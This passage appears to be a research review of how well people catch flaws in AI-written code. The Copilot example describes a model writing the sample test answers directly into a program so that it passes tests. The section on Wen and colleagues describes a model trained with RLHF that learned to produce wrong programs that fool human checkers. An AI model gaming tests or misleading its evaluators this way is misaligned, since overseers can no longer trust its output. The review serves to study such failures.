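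Courses in secure coding and exercises in attacking practice websites would teach reviewers more directly about vulnerabilities. Elder and colleagues' students took a semester-long course, but they weren't tested at the start, so the course doesn't show how much such training helps. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, and the PSP figures come from programs that engineers wrote during the course, so neither shows how much people remember later. Grazioli, Nichols and Vallespir themselves warn against assuming that engineers will do as well at work, where colleagues interrupt them and they have several projects at once.

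A company that plans to train its reviewers anyway could measure both the benefit and the forgetting by staggering the course. A randomly chosen half would take it now, and the rest would take it three months later. Everyone would review a new mix of flawed and sound changes at the start, after the first group's course, and after the second group's. The second test would compare trained and untrained reviewers who have had equal practice at the test. The third would show how much the first group had forgotten, with the newly trained group for comparison. If each person reviewed only one flawed change per test, the company would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of flaws caught. It would need fewer people if each reviewed several flawed changes.

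## Experiments with assistants that suggest insecure code

Some researchers, unlike Kharma and colleagues, look closely at whether developers accept insecure code from an assistant. They give developers a task and an assistant whose code is or may be insecure, then examine the finished program. These developers have to review the assistant's code, but they also write the requests and want to finish the task.

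### Two early experiments that disagreed

Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, where programmers manage memory by hand and a small mistake can let an attacker take over the program. Half the students had an AI assistant. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that these students introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

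*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported less reassuring results from a study of 47 people, most of them students. On four of five tasks, the 33 people with an assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than the 14 without one. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. In one task, which closely resembled the reports example, the program had to open a file at an address supplied as input but open nothing outside the folder `/safedir`.

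The choice of programming language may explain part of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues' results were mixed on their only C task, and Sandoval points out that people make so many mistakes in C anyway that a difference between the groups could be hard to detect. Both teams used versions of OpenAI's Codex, which newer models have superseded, so neither result shows how insecure today's suggestions are. Sandoval's distinction between the code a model produces and the code a person keeps after editing or rejecting suggestions still applies.

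### A suggestion that everyone should refuse

To compare how readily people accept insecure code, researchers can offer everyone the same insecure code. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, did this with 76 freelance developers who had to store users' passwords. In three of the four conditions, the developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5, the old hash function. An invented suggestion of this kind might look like this in Python:

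```python
def store_password(user, password):
    user.password_hash = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
    user.save()

def check_password(user, password):
    return user.password_hash == hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The first function hashes the password and saves the hash. The second hashes whatever someone types at login and checks whether it matches the saved hash. The flaw is subtle because a test that logs in with the right password and then tries a wrong one will pass.

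A thief who steals the hashes can test guesses quickly. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. If the thief's computer calculates ten billion MD5 hashes a second, it can try every one of these passwords in 21 seconds. Functions designed for passwords, such as bcrypt and Argon2, deliberately make each guess slow. If they limit the same computer to 100,000 guesses a second, the search takes 24 days.

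The code also lacks a salt, a random value that a program stores for each user and mixes with the password before hashing. Without salts, two users with the same password have the same hash, so the thief can hash each guess once and compare the result with every stolen hash. Salts would force the thief to repeat the 24-day search for every user.

A developer may know that MD5 is outdated without knowing why it is wrong for storing passwords. MD5 is notorious because people can construct two different inputs with the same hash, but the problem for passwords is its speed. SHA-256 is newer and doesn't have that weakness, but it is also fast, so replacing MD5 with a single round of SHA-256 leaves most of the problem in place.

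Naiakshina and colleagues studied three remedies: a prompt to consider security, a warning about insecure AI suggestions, and written guidelines on password storage from OWASP and the US standards agency NIST. These improved security awareness. The prompts and guidelines also reduced the use of insecure code, according to a summary in Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), *From Preventive to Reactive*. But 32% of the developers who received a warning still accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure and often said they were confident in their choice.

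Those developers had a reason to check the suggestion and still judged it wrongly, so most of their mistakes seem to come from a lack of knowledge. Similarly, in the experiment by Braz and colleagues on human-written code, 39% of reviewers given only a security instruction missed the use of MD5. The 32% figure is imprecise, however. If the participants were split into four equal groups of 19 and only one group received the warning, 32% would be 6 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 57%.

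Unlike a general warning, guidelines can name the right choice. OWASP's advice on password storage recommends a version of Argon2, so a developer who reads it can tell when the assistant suggests something else, even without understanding why that matters.

People may also check some kinds of assistant less carefully than others. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Oh and colleagues (2024) studied how 30 professional developers responded to insecure suggestions. Developers whose tool generated code on request were more likely to include insecure code than those with a code-completion tool or no tool. Perhaps people read a long block of code less closely than a short completion, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

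### One sentence about security

In the first half of 2024, Yardim and colleagues tested a security instruction with ordinary assistants, mainly ChatGPT. They asked 80 freelancers to program a website's registration page and randomly divided them into four groups of 20. They gave two groups the instruction "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." They told one of these groups and one of the other two to use an AI tool of their choice.

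The table describes each person's first submission. To meet the industry standard, a solution had to score at least 6 out of 7 for security, for example by using bcrypt with a random salt.

| Instruction | Stored passwords as plain text | Met the industry standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
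| Both | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

(Yardim and colleagues' text gives 7 plain-text submissions in the last group, but their list of participants and their total of 41 both imply 6.)

The sentence about security raised the share of people who met the standard from 4 of 40 to 19 of 40. Telling people to use AI did not produce a similar increase. The assistant could have explained bcrypt, but this was little help to people who asked it only how to make registration work.

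Yardim and colleagues then asked everyone who had stored the passwords in plain text to store them securely. Of the 32 people asked in the two groups that had not received this instruction before, 16 then met the industry standard, so their first attempt had failed mainly through inattention. The other 16 still fell short, although they could search the web or ask an assistant. Three people who declined to change their code believed that it encrypted the passwords, but it only encoded them in Base64, which anyone can reverse.

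Of the 20 people who received both instructions, 13 reported using an assistant. None of these 13 stored plain text, but four used a fast hash without a salt (SHA-256 in three cases and MD5 in one), even though nobody had manipulated their assistants. Six of the seven who did not use an assistant stored plain text. This doesn't prove the assistants helped, because these seven had ignored one of their two instructions and may have read the task less carefully.

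### Years of programming and security experience

If experienced developers are better at rejecting bad suggestions, their finished programs should be more secure. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect among 159 developers recruited on a freelancing platform. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. All of them wrote a small Python web application where users could register, log in and manage a list of websites. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then gave each working program one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

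The average score among the 138 working programs was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, although the one between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

Programming experience had a small but statistically significant effect. Jost and colleagues give two odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation, or about five years: 1.43 in their text and 1.23 in their table of results. The lower figure fits their other data better. Their calculation in the text uses a success rate of 30% at average experience, but participants earned 41% of the available points. Starting from 41%, an odds ratio of 1.23 raises the rate to 46%, so five more years of experience are associated with about a quarter of a point more on the five-point score. Even the higher odds ratio implies a difference of less than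 half a point. The correlation between years of experience and score was 0.20, almost the same as the 0.22 that Basili and Selby found for fault-finding in the 1980s.

Jost and colleagues found that participants with security experience averaged 1.95 points, compared with 2.20 for those without it. But they note that in Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the assistant's output. The next table splits the two averages by group.

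| Group | Security experience | No security experience |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| Free Gemini | 2.04 | 2.12 |
| Paid Gemini | 2.00 | 2.68 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from users of paid Gemini, only 19 of whom had no security experience. Jost and colleagues suggest that people with a security background may have been overconfident, or that those without one may have relied more on Gemini or asked it about security more often. The researchers could not check either explanation because they had only the finished code, not the prompts. The gap may also be due to chance, since the odds ratio for security experience is not statistically significant in either the text (0.75, p = 0.058) or the table (0.77, p = 0.151).

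The margin of error in the table runs from 0.55 to 1.10, which makes a large benefit unlikely. But "security experience" was another yes-or-no measure, covering anything from a short course to a degree. The analysis also adjusted for how confident people were that they could develop secure software. If training improves both skill and confidence, this adjustment can hide part of its effect. The result therefore counts against choosing reviewers by a yes-or-no question about security experience, but it is weak evidence about training in the specific flaws that the programs contained.

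### Flaws that people did not ask about

Some of those flaws were far more common than others. Each percentage is the share of working programs in one of Jost and colleagues' groups that contained a given flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
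| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Gemini's users did better mainly at avoiding SQL injection and insecure password storage, the two flaws that developers without AI already avoided most often. When asked about their security practices, 19 participants said they had taken measures against SQL injection, but only 4 mentioned cross-site request forgery and 2 cross-site scripting. A program without protection against request forgery works normally and contains no suspicious line, so the developer has to know that a protection is missing, much as Braz and colleagues' reviewers had to notice that nothing prevented a negative number of vacation days.

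Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without AI. In one task, the program had to connect securely to a server. A server proves its identity with a certificate, and the program should check both that the certificate is valid and that it belongs to the intended server. Without the second check, an attacker could present a valid certificate for a different server. None of the 44 programs made this check, with or without Copilot.

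The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet only 4 of the 44 disagreed with the statement that they had solved this task securely. In the other task, letting a desktop program read a Gmail inbox with the user's permission, Copilot raised the share of fully working solutions from 45% to 91%, but again nobody's code was fully secure. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of the developers' background on security in either task. However, comparing developers by experience can't show how much a piece of knowledge would help if none of them have it.

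Only seven people mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. Mousavi and colleagues later took 38 saved conversations and added a request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". For the server connection, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the program could use an outdated security protocol, and 42% of the missing server-name checks. For the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the missing protections. This general request would therefore have removed some of the flaws without the developer having to recognise them, but others would have required a more specific one.

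### Writing, prompting and reviewing at once

In most of these experiments, a secure program doesn't show that the participant who submitted it is a good reviewer. The participant may have written the secure part alone, or asked for it in the prompt and copied the answer without reading it. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, the effect of programming experience is estimated partly from people who had no assistant, and so no suggestions to review.

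The table uses invented figures to show how misleading this can be. In it, a developer who asks for security gets insecure code 20% of the time instead of 60%, and a good reviewer catches and fixes 30% of insecure suggestions, compared with 10% for a poor one.

| Developer | Insecure suggestions | Of these, accepted | Insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for security, reviews well | 20% | 70% | 14% |
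| Asks for security, reviews poorly | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Doesn't ask, reviews well | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Doesn't ask, reviews poorly | 60% | 90% | 54% |

If a course taught developers to ask the assistant for secure code and raised the share of flaws they detect from 10% to 30%, the share of their programs that are insecure would fall from 54% to 14%. Learning to ask for secure code would by itself lower it to 18%. When the same developers review a colleague's change, they can't influence the prompt, so the course would only improve their detection rate, and they would still miss 70% of flaws.

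If an assistant almost never suggests insecure code for a task, good and poor reviewers will submit equally secure programs. A researcher might then conclude that training makes no difference, although it could matter a great deal on the rare occasions when the assistant does suggest insecure code.

Screen recordings show how prompting and reviewing affect each other. Before their experiment with freelancers, Yardim and colleagues recorded 21 computer science students working on a similar task in 2023. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one student, who had trouble installing it and asked for a way to hash passwords without adding libraries. ChatGPT then suggested SHA-256 without a salt, and the student used it. Another student adopted everything ChatGPT suggested in one answer except bcrypt, and later said they would have stored passwords securely at a company. Both ended up with insecure code,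 but neither had just overlooked a flaw in ChatGPT's first suggestion. A count of insecure programs doesn't distinguish these students from someone who reads a line containing MD5 and thinks it is fine.

The recordings also suggest that what people say about trust is a poor guide to how carefully they review. Fourteen of the 21 students said they did not trust AI assistants' security suggestions, and eleven stressed the importance of checking the answers. Only two checked each piece of code before using it.

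Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them use a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a programming task of their choice that did not mention security requirements. None asked for security in the first prompt, even though they had just discussed it. Two noticed security problems. One read the model's code for updating a user profile and saw that it took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included an attack that the engineer had not thought of.

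Only the engineer who read the profile code caught a flaw by reviewing it. The two engineers who succeeded had started their careers at different times relative to the arrival of AI tools, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that this timing did not reliably predict who would do well. But with only two successes among 14 people, they could hardly have detected a link. Nobody in the sample had more than five years' experience, so the results don't cover veterans.

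Naiakshina and colleagues offered everyone the same insecure suggestion, which removes most of the differences in prompting. Developers in such an experiment can still ignore the assistant and write the code alone, and accepting the suggestion lets them finish sooner. A colleague reviewing the same code has less to gain from accepting it, but also knows less about what the developer intended. To measure reviewing on its own, researchers have to give people finished code and ask only whether it is sound.

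## Experiments in which people judge finished code from a model

When researchers know which pieces of finished code are wrong, they can count how many of those pieces reviewers approve. They can also show everyone the same code and change only its label, to see whether people review it differently when they think a machine wrote it.

### Training a model to pass a quick check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training language models, makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly. But people sometimes give high ratings to wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

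For the programming part of the experiment, Wen and colleagues hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Each student read a programming puzzle and a model's solution, and had ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. They could run it on their own inputs. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, an average of 34. The students had no other task, and accurate verdicts earned them more money, so few of their misses can have come from not looking for faults.

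The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they used a substitute. In a pilot, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

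| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students thus caught 52% of wrong programs after the model's training, down from 70%. Their judgments of the trained model's programs were little better than chance. Their approval rate rose by 14 percentage points, although the share of correct programs hardly changed. They spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the training, but with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

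### Why the remaining faults are harder to see

Such a reward changes the faults that reviewers encounter. In an invented example, the task is to check whether a list contains a repeated number.

```python
def has_repeat_a(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        if xs[i] == xs[i + 1]:
            return True
    return False

def has_repeat_b(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        if xs[i] == xs[i + 1]:
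            return True
    return False
```

Both functions go through the list and compare each number with the next one. The first also tries to compare the last number with the one after it, which doesn't exist, so it crashes on a list such as `[1, 2, 3]`. The second avoids this crash, but it finds a repeated number only when two copies are next to each other, so it gives the wrong answer for `[1, 2, 1]`.

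Suppose the two easiest tests use the lists `[4, 4]` and `[1, 2, 3]`. The first function crashes on `[1, 2, 3]` and gets no reward. The second function passes both tests and gets the same reward as a correct program. Training on this reward makes the first kind of fault rarer but not the second. A reviewer who tries a couple of short lists will approve the second function because it passes them, which is also why the model was rewarded for it.

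Reviewers can therefore catch fewer faults without getting worse at reviewing. Suppose that of 100 wrong programs, 70 have an obvious fault that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 30 have a subtle one that they catch 25% of the time. They will catch about 70 in total. If training the model changes the mix to 42 obvious faults and 58 subtle ones, the same reviewers will catch about 52. In this invented example, the change in mix alone produces a fall as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured.

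In the real experiment, the trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do one part of the job) and more complicated loops and conditions. Students who couldn't follow the logic relied on running tests, which these programs tended to pass. For one puzzle, the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find because it was in a short, separate function.

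When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, more of its programs were correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding a superficial check. But a subtle flaw by definition passes all the available tests, so even this stricter reward would not discourage it. A model trained this way could still produce the faulty path check in the reports example if nobody had written a test with a neighbouring folder.

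The model in this experiment was small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the programs were solutions to puzzles rather than changes to working software. The effect could be quite different in size for current models. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare students of different ability, so their results don't show how well more training would have protected the evaluators.

### Telling correct patches from plausible ones

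Reviewers of security fixes often see plausible patches, which compile and pass the relevant tests but may still be wrong. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci planned an experiment with such patches and published the plan in 2022, before running it, as *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*. They published the results in 2024. The patches came from automatic program repair tools, not a chat model. Most of the tools were general, and one specialised in security.

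The reviewers were 72 master's students in Amsterdam, most of whom had never looked for vulnerabilities before the course. They received an hour and a half of training in recognising common vulnerabilities and, a week later, an introduction to repair tools. In a three-hour session, they then studied seven real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with several candidate patches. They classified each patch as correct, partially correct (it removes the vulnerability but may break something else) or wrong. All the patches had passed their tests, so the students had to judge them by reading.

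The students called 43% of the wrong patches wrong and 11% of them correct. They recognised only 24% of the correct patches. Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones, which they find encouraging because reviewers could quickly discard bad fixes. But the students may have been reluctant to call any patch correct, which would produce the same pattern. They were about twice as likely to approve a correct patch as a wrong one, which is better evidence of skill.

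Review at that level of skill helps but leaves many errors. Suppose a tool offers 100 plausible patches, 40 correct and 60 wrong, and a team adopts only those that a student calls correct. At the rates above, the team would adopt about 10 correct patches and 7 wrong ones. The review cuts the share of wrong patches from 60% to about 40%, but it also rejects three-quarters of the correct ones.

Some students rejected correct patches because the patches deleted code. For one vulnerability, three of the candidate patches correctly removed a loop that served no purpose. Several students thought necessary code was now missing, while others saw that the loop was useless. A correct patch can therefore look wrong to a reviewer who doesn't understand the surrounding program.

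Papotti and colleagues had no untrained group, so the 43% can't be credited to the training. The result does suggest that an hour and a half of general instruction is not enough for beginners to judge plausible patches reliably. In a survey after the experiment, 41% of respondents agreed that the training had been sufficient, and some asked for more detail or a live demonstration of how people find such vulnerabilities.

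### Labels that change which patch people choose

After the students had judged the patches and chosen one for each vulnerability, the researchers told them that one of the patches came from a tool designed for security and let them choose again. This was true for half the students, but for the other half the patch actually came from a general tool. Both groups chose the patches attributed to the security tool more often than before, whether or not those patches were correct.

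Even the true label was a poor guide, because the real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Among the students who were told the true label, Papotti and colleagues counted 17 switches from a correct patch to a wrong one and 36 from one wrong patch to another. Nobody chose again without a new label, so some students may have switched simply because they reconsidered. But reconsidering should have improved the choices on balance, and the researchers did not see that. They suspect authority bias, the tendency to defer to an apparent expert.

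The label "AI" had the opposite effect on students in Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. The researchers recruited 111 master's students from three universities and 14 professionals from three companies, and analysed the answers of 79 students and all 14 professionals. They excluded 26 people, more than a fifth of those who had agreed to the use of their answers. These people had failed at least five of eight easy questions about the patches, such as the name of a newly added method, so they were barely reading the code.

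Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities. One, in the Java library Apache Commons Compress, closely resembled the flaw in the reports example, because a crafted archive could write files into a neighbouring folder whose name began with the name of the permitted one. For each vulnerability, participants chose between a patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without knowing their source. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and an AI model the other, and let them change their choice. They attributed the chosen patch to a person half the time and to an AI model the other half.

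| | Switched after hearing that AI wrote their choice | Switched after hearing that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 of 158 (19%) | 10 of 158 (6%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

The students who switched away from a patch presented as human-written were presumably having second thoughts, so the AI label itself accounts for a difference of about 13 percentage points. Professionals showed no such difference, and Iannone and colleagues suggest that experienced people may rely more on their own technical judgement. However, 2 switches out of 28 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%, so professionals could be just as biased as the students and the experiment would quite possibly have missed it.

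This experiment measured preference more than detection. The researchers had checked that both patches in every pair removed the vulnerability and preserved the program's behaviour, so switching between them did no harm. If one patch had been subtly wrong, a bias against AI could have helped or harmed the program, depending on which patch was labelled as AI-written.

The participants' reasons are more relevant to detection. Students mentioned security in 49% of their explanations and professionals in 27%, while professionals mentioned good coding practices more often. Iannone and colleagues think the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew that both patches had passed the tests. If so, people who were able to judge the fix may have focused on style instead. That is harmless when both patches work, but if one did not, they could miss the flaw through inattention.

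### Labels that change how people read

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The practitioners came from 20 organisations and had worked in the industry for an average of seven years. The researchers labelled some sections as the work of an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI, although people had written all the code. Different participants saw the same section with and without the label, so any difference in reading came from the label.

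Participants looked longer at labelled code. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line section and about 5 seconds (33%) longer on a six-line section with nested conditions. The label made almost no difference for short, simple sections. The overall increase was clear, but its size in any one section is uncertain because reading speeds varied so much.

Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close reading rather than skimming. The label did not change this distance, although many participants said they had reviewed AI-written code more thoroughly. The researchers conclude that people spent more time on AI-written code but gave it the same scrutiny. This conclusion depends heavily on the measure, since someone who stops to work out what a line does may look at it for longer without making shorter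 jumps.

The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the whole section. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some repeatedly compared the code with the prompt to check that the tool had followed it, while others read the prompt first to learn what the code was for. A label without a prompt might therefore have added less time.

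The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them people found. In Baum and colleagues' experiment on human-written code, each extra 15 minutes of reviewing was associated with finding about one more defect. At that rate, adding 15 seconds to each review would yield one more defect in every 60 reviews. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that reviewers would have to direct the extra looking unusually well for it to matter much.

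In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java projects with code from GitHub Copilot. The researchers had deliberately chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, so the code contained 12 bugs. Participants had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code, and could run it and ask Copilot for help. A randomly chosen half knew that Copilot had written the code. Eleven of the other 14 said afterwards that they had not realised this.

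The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person (p = 0.04). Informed participants also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the code. They seemed to search it more and use Copilot more often, though the evidence for both was weaker. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from Copilot's help with the repairs rather than from spotting more bugs. Tang and colleagues counted only successful repairs, so someone who noticed a bug but couldn't fix it got no credit.

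If the benefit is real, labelling AI-written code is a very easy way to get it. The label probably works like an instruction to look for security problems, by making people check code they would otherwise have trusted. If so, the benefit should fade in a team where AI writes most of the code, because reviewers can't use a label on nearly every change to decide which changes need more attention. Neither experiment measured false alarms.

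### The same knowledge with fewer clues

Much of the knowledge a reviewer needs is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. The flaw in Apache Commons Compress was in code written by people, but a model could easily make the same mistake, and a reviewer would need the same knowledge to catch it. Tang and colleagues' participants mostly used their ordinary methods on Copilot's code. They read it to understand its purpose, followed the logic step by step, ran it and inspected the output.

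Some of Copilot's mistakes did strike them as strange. In a program about a zoo, its code for creating a lion dealt with feathers. In another task, it wrote the answers to the sample tests directly into the program instead of calculating them. The first mistake is easy to spot with common knowledge about animals. The second is more dangerous, because such a program passes the tests, and a reviewer who has never seen a human colleague do this may not think to check for it. But it takes a reviewer only a few minutes to learn to check for it.

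Reviewers also have to learn which signs of quality they can still trust. In Tang and colleagues' study, 11 of 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, and some thought it better than human code. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, 86% of participants said readability influenced their choices, and 82% said comments did. Tidy code from a human may be a sign of care, but a model can produce good names and detailed comments for wrong code as easily as for right code, so they are weaker evidence that its code is correct. Passing a few simple tests is also weaker evidence if the model's training selected for passing such tests.

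A human author can also explain an odd decision. One game developer told Khojah and colleagues that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason, but that the same code from an AI model immediately looks suspicious. Twelve of the 32 participants said they had judged AI-labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for problems of style and consistency, while those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. A reviewer who expects the wrong kind of mistake will spend the extra time in the wrong place. A team could easily correct this by showing its reviewers real mistakes from the model it uses.

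The evidence therefore favours the view that reviewers of AI-written code need mostly the same knowledge as before, plus a little about how models go wrong. The evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers gave the same reviewers matching flaws in code from people and from models. If this view is right, domain training should become more useful as models improve, since the flaws that anyone can catch will disappear first. Suppose training raises detection of subtle faults from 25% to 60% and leaves detection of obvious ones at 90%. When 30% of faults are subtle, as in the earlier example, training raises overall detection from about 70% to 81%. When 58% are subtle, training raises it from about 52% to 73%, which is almost twice the gain.

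## Trials that give the reviewer an AI assistant

A team could give its reviewers an AI assistant instead of training them. A second model reads the code and lists suspected faults with explanations, and the human reviewer decides which to accept and whether to add any. The list could prevent both kinds of miss, because it points reviewers to lines they weren't looking at and can supply facts they don't know, such as that MD5 is too fast to be safe for storing passwords.

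### An early critic at OpenAI

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code that ChatGPT had written. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

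Contractors from the same pool also reviewed the code without AI. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. After reading the contractors' reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the gap to three causes, which they ranked by judgement rather than measurement. The most important was that people made fewer comments, followed by missing domain knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then by the difficulty of some bugs.

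Other contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it. The researchers compared these combined reviews with those by people alone and by CriticGPT alone, using bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that a person had already caught. The combined reviews were much more complete than those by people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented faults and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than those by people alone. So the contractors improved CriticGPT's reviews mainly by deleting bad comments, and less often by adding their own.

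One of the printed examples is the `/safedir` task from Perry and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT's solution used `startswith`, as in the reports example, and CriticGPT warned that an attacker could bypass the check with a similarly named folder. A reviewer who didn't know this trick would have learned it from the comment. Because the researchers chose the example, it shows that an assistant can supply this kind of knowledge, but not how often it does.

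### Professionals who started from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether AI comments make professionals faster or more thorough. Their 29 participants, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing planted issues. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, and a third started from one by ChatGPT (GPT-4). The rest started from a review listing every planted issue, which the researchers had written but told participants was automatic.

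| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review led people to report more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. It did not save time, and even the complete review showed no sign of doing so, because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

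The reviews that ChatGPT supplied contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers working without AI found half of the issues. If those given ChatGPT's review had also found half themselves, independently of what ChatGPT found, their final reviews would have contained about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5), but they contained 50%. Part of the shortfall may be because ChatGPT and the reviewers probably found the same easy issues. ChatGPT's comments also seem to have steered the reviewers. The 24 reviews written without AI commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those that started from ChatGPT's review.

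The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from ChatGPT's review. The odds ratio for finding a planted issue with the review was 1.0, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 2. From a baseline of 50%, the detection rate with the review could be anywhere between 33% and 66%. Years of programming experience didn't predict who found the issues, although more experienced people were more confident in their reviews.

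Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after people have finished their own. Reviewers should then still find the flaws they would have found without the AI, but this approach can't save time, and the experiment did not test it. Many working developers worry about steering. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% were often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Developers suggested ways to deal with the other serious problems of AI-assisted review, but not with that one.

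The experiment provides little evidence about domain training, because the researchers deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand. Most of the planted issues were also maintenance problems, such as duplicated code, rather than errors in what the program did.

### Who gains from the help

If an assistant can replace training, people with little training should gain most from it. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found that novices gained more than experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Security analysts do this to study malware or look for vulnerabilities in software they didn't write. In the trial, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs, one with an AI assistant and one without, and the researchers chose at random which program came with the assistant.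 The assistant could summarise functions, give them meaningful names and point out possible vulnerabilities.

With the assistant, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. The experts gained almost nothing, and the assistant sometimes harmed their work with made-up information, particularly when they used it to identify vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence that AI help can substitute for training, but it concerns understanding a program more than catching its flaws. The researchers also grouped participants by self-reported expertise, and even the novices had some experience, because the study recruited people who already used AI for this kind of work, including students who had taken courses in malware analysis.

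Fixing a vulnerability is closer to review, because the developer has to judge whether the assistant's patch works. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan for such an experiment and results from a small pilot. Eight PhD students with basic to intermediate Python experience each repaired two programs by hand and two with GPT-4o-mini, with 20 minutes for each. They could see some of the tests. Hidden tests then checked the repairs against other versions of the attack.

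| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 min | 13.8 min |
| Passed all tests, including the hidden ones | 7 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
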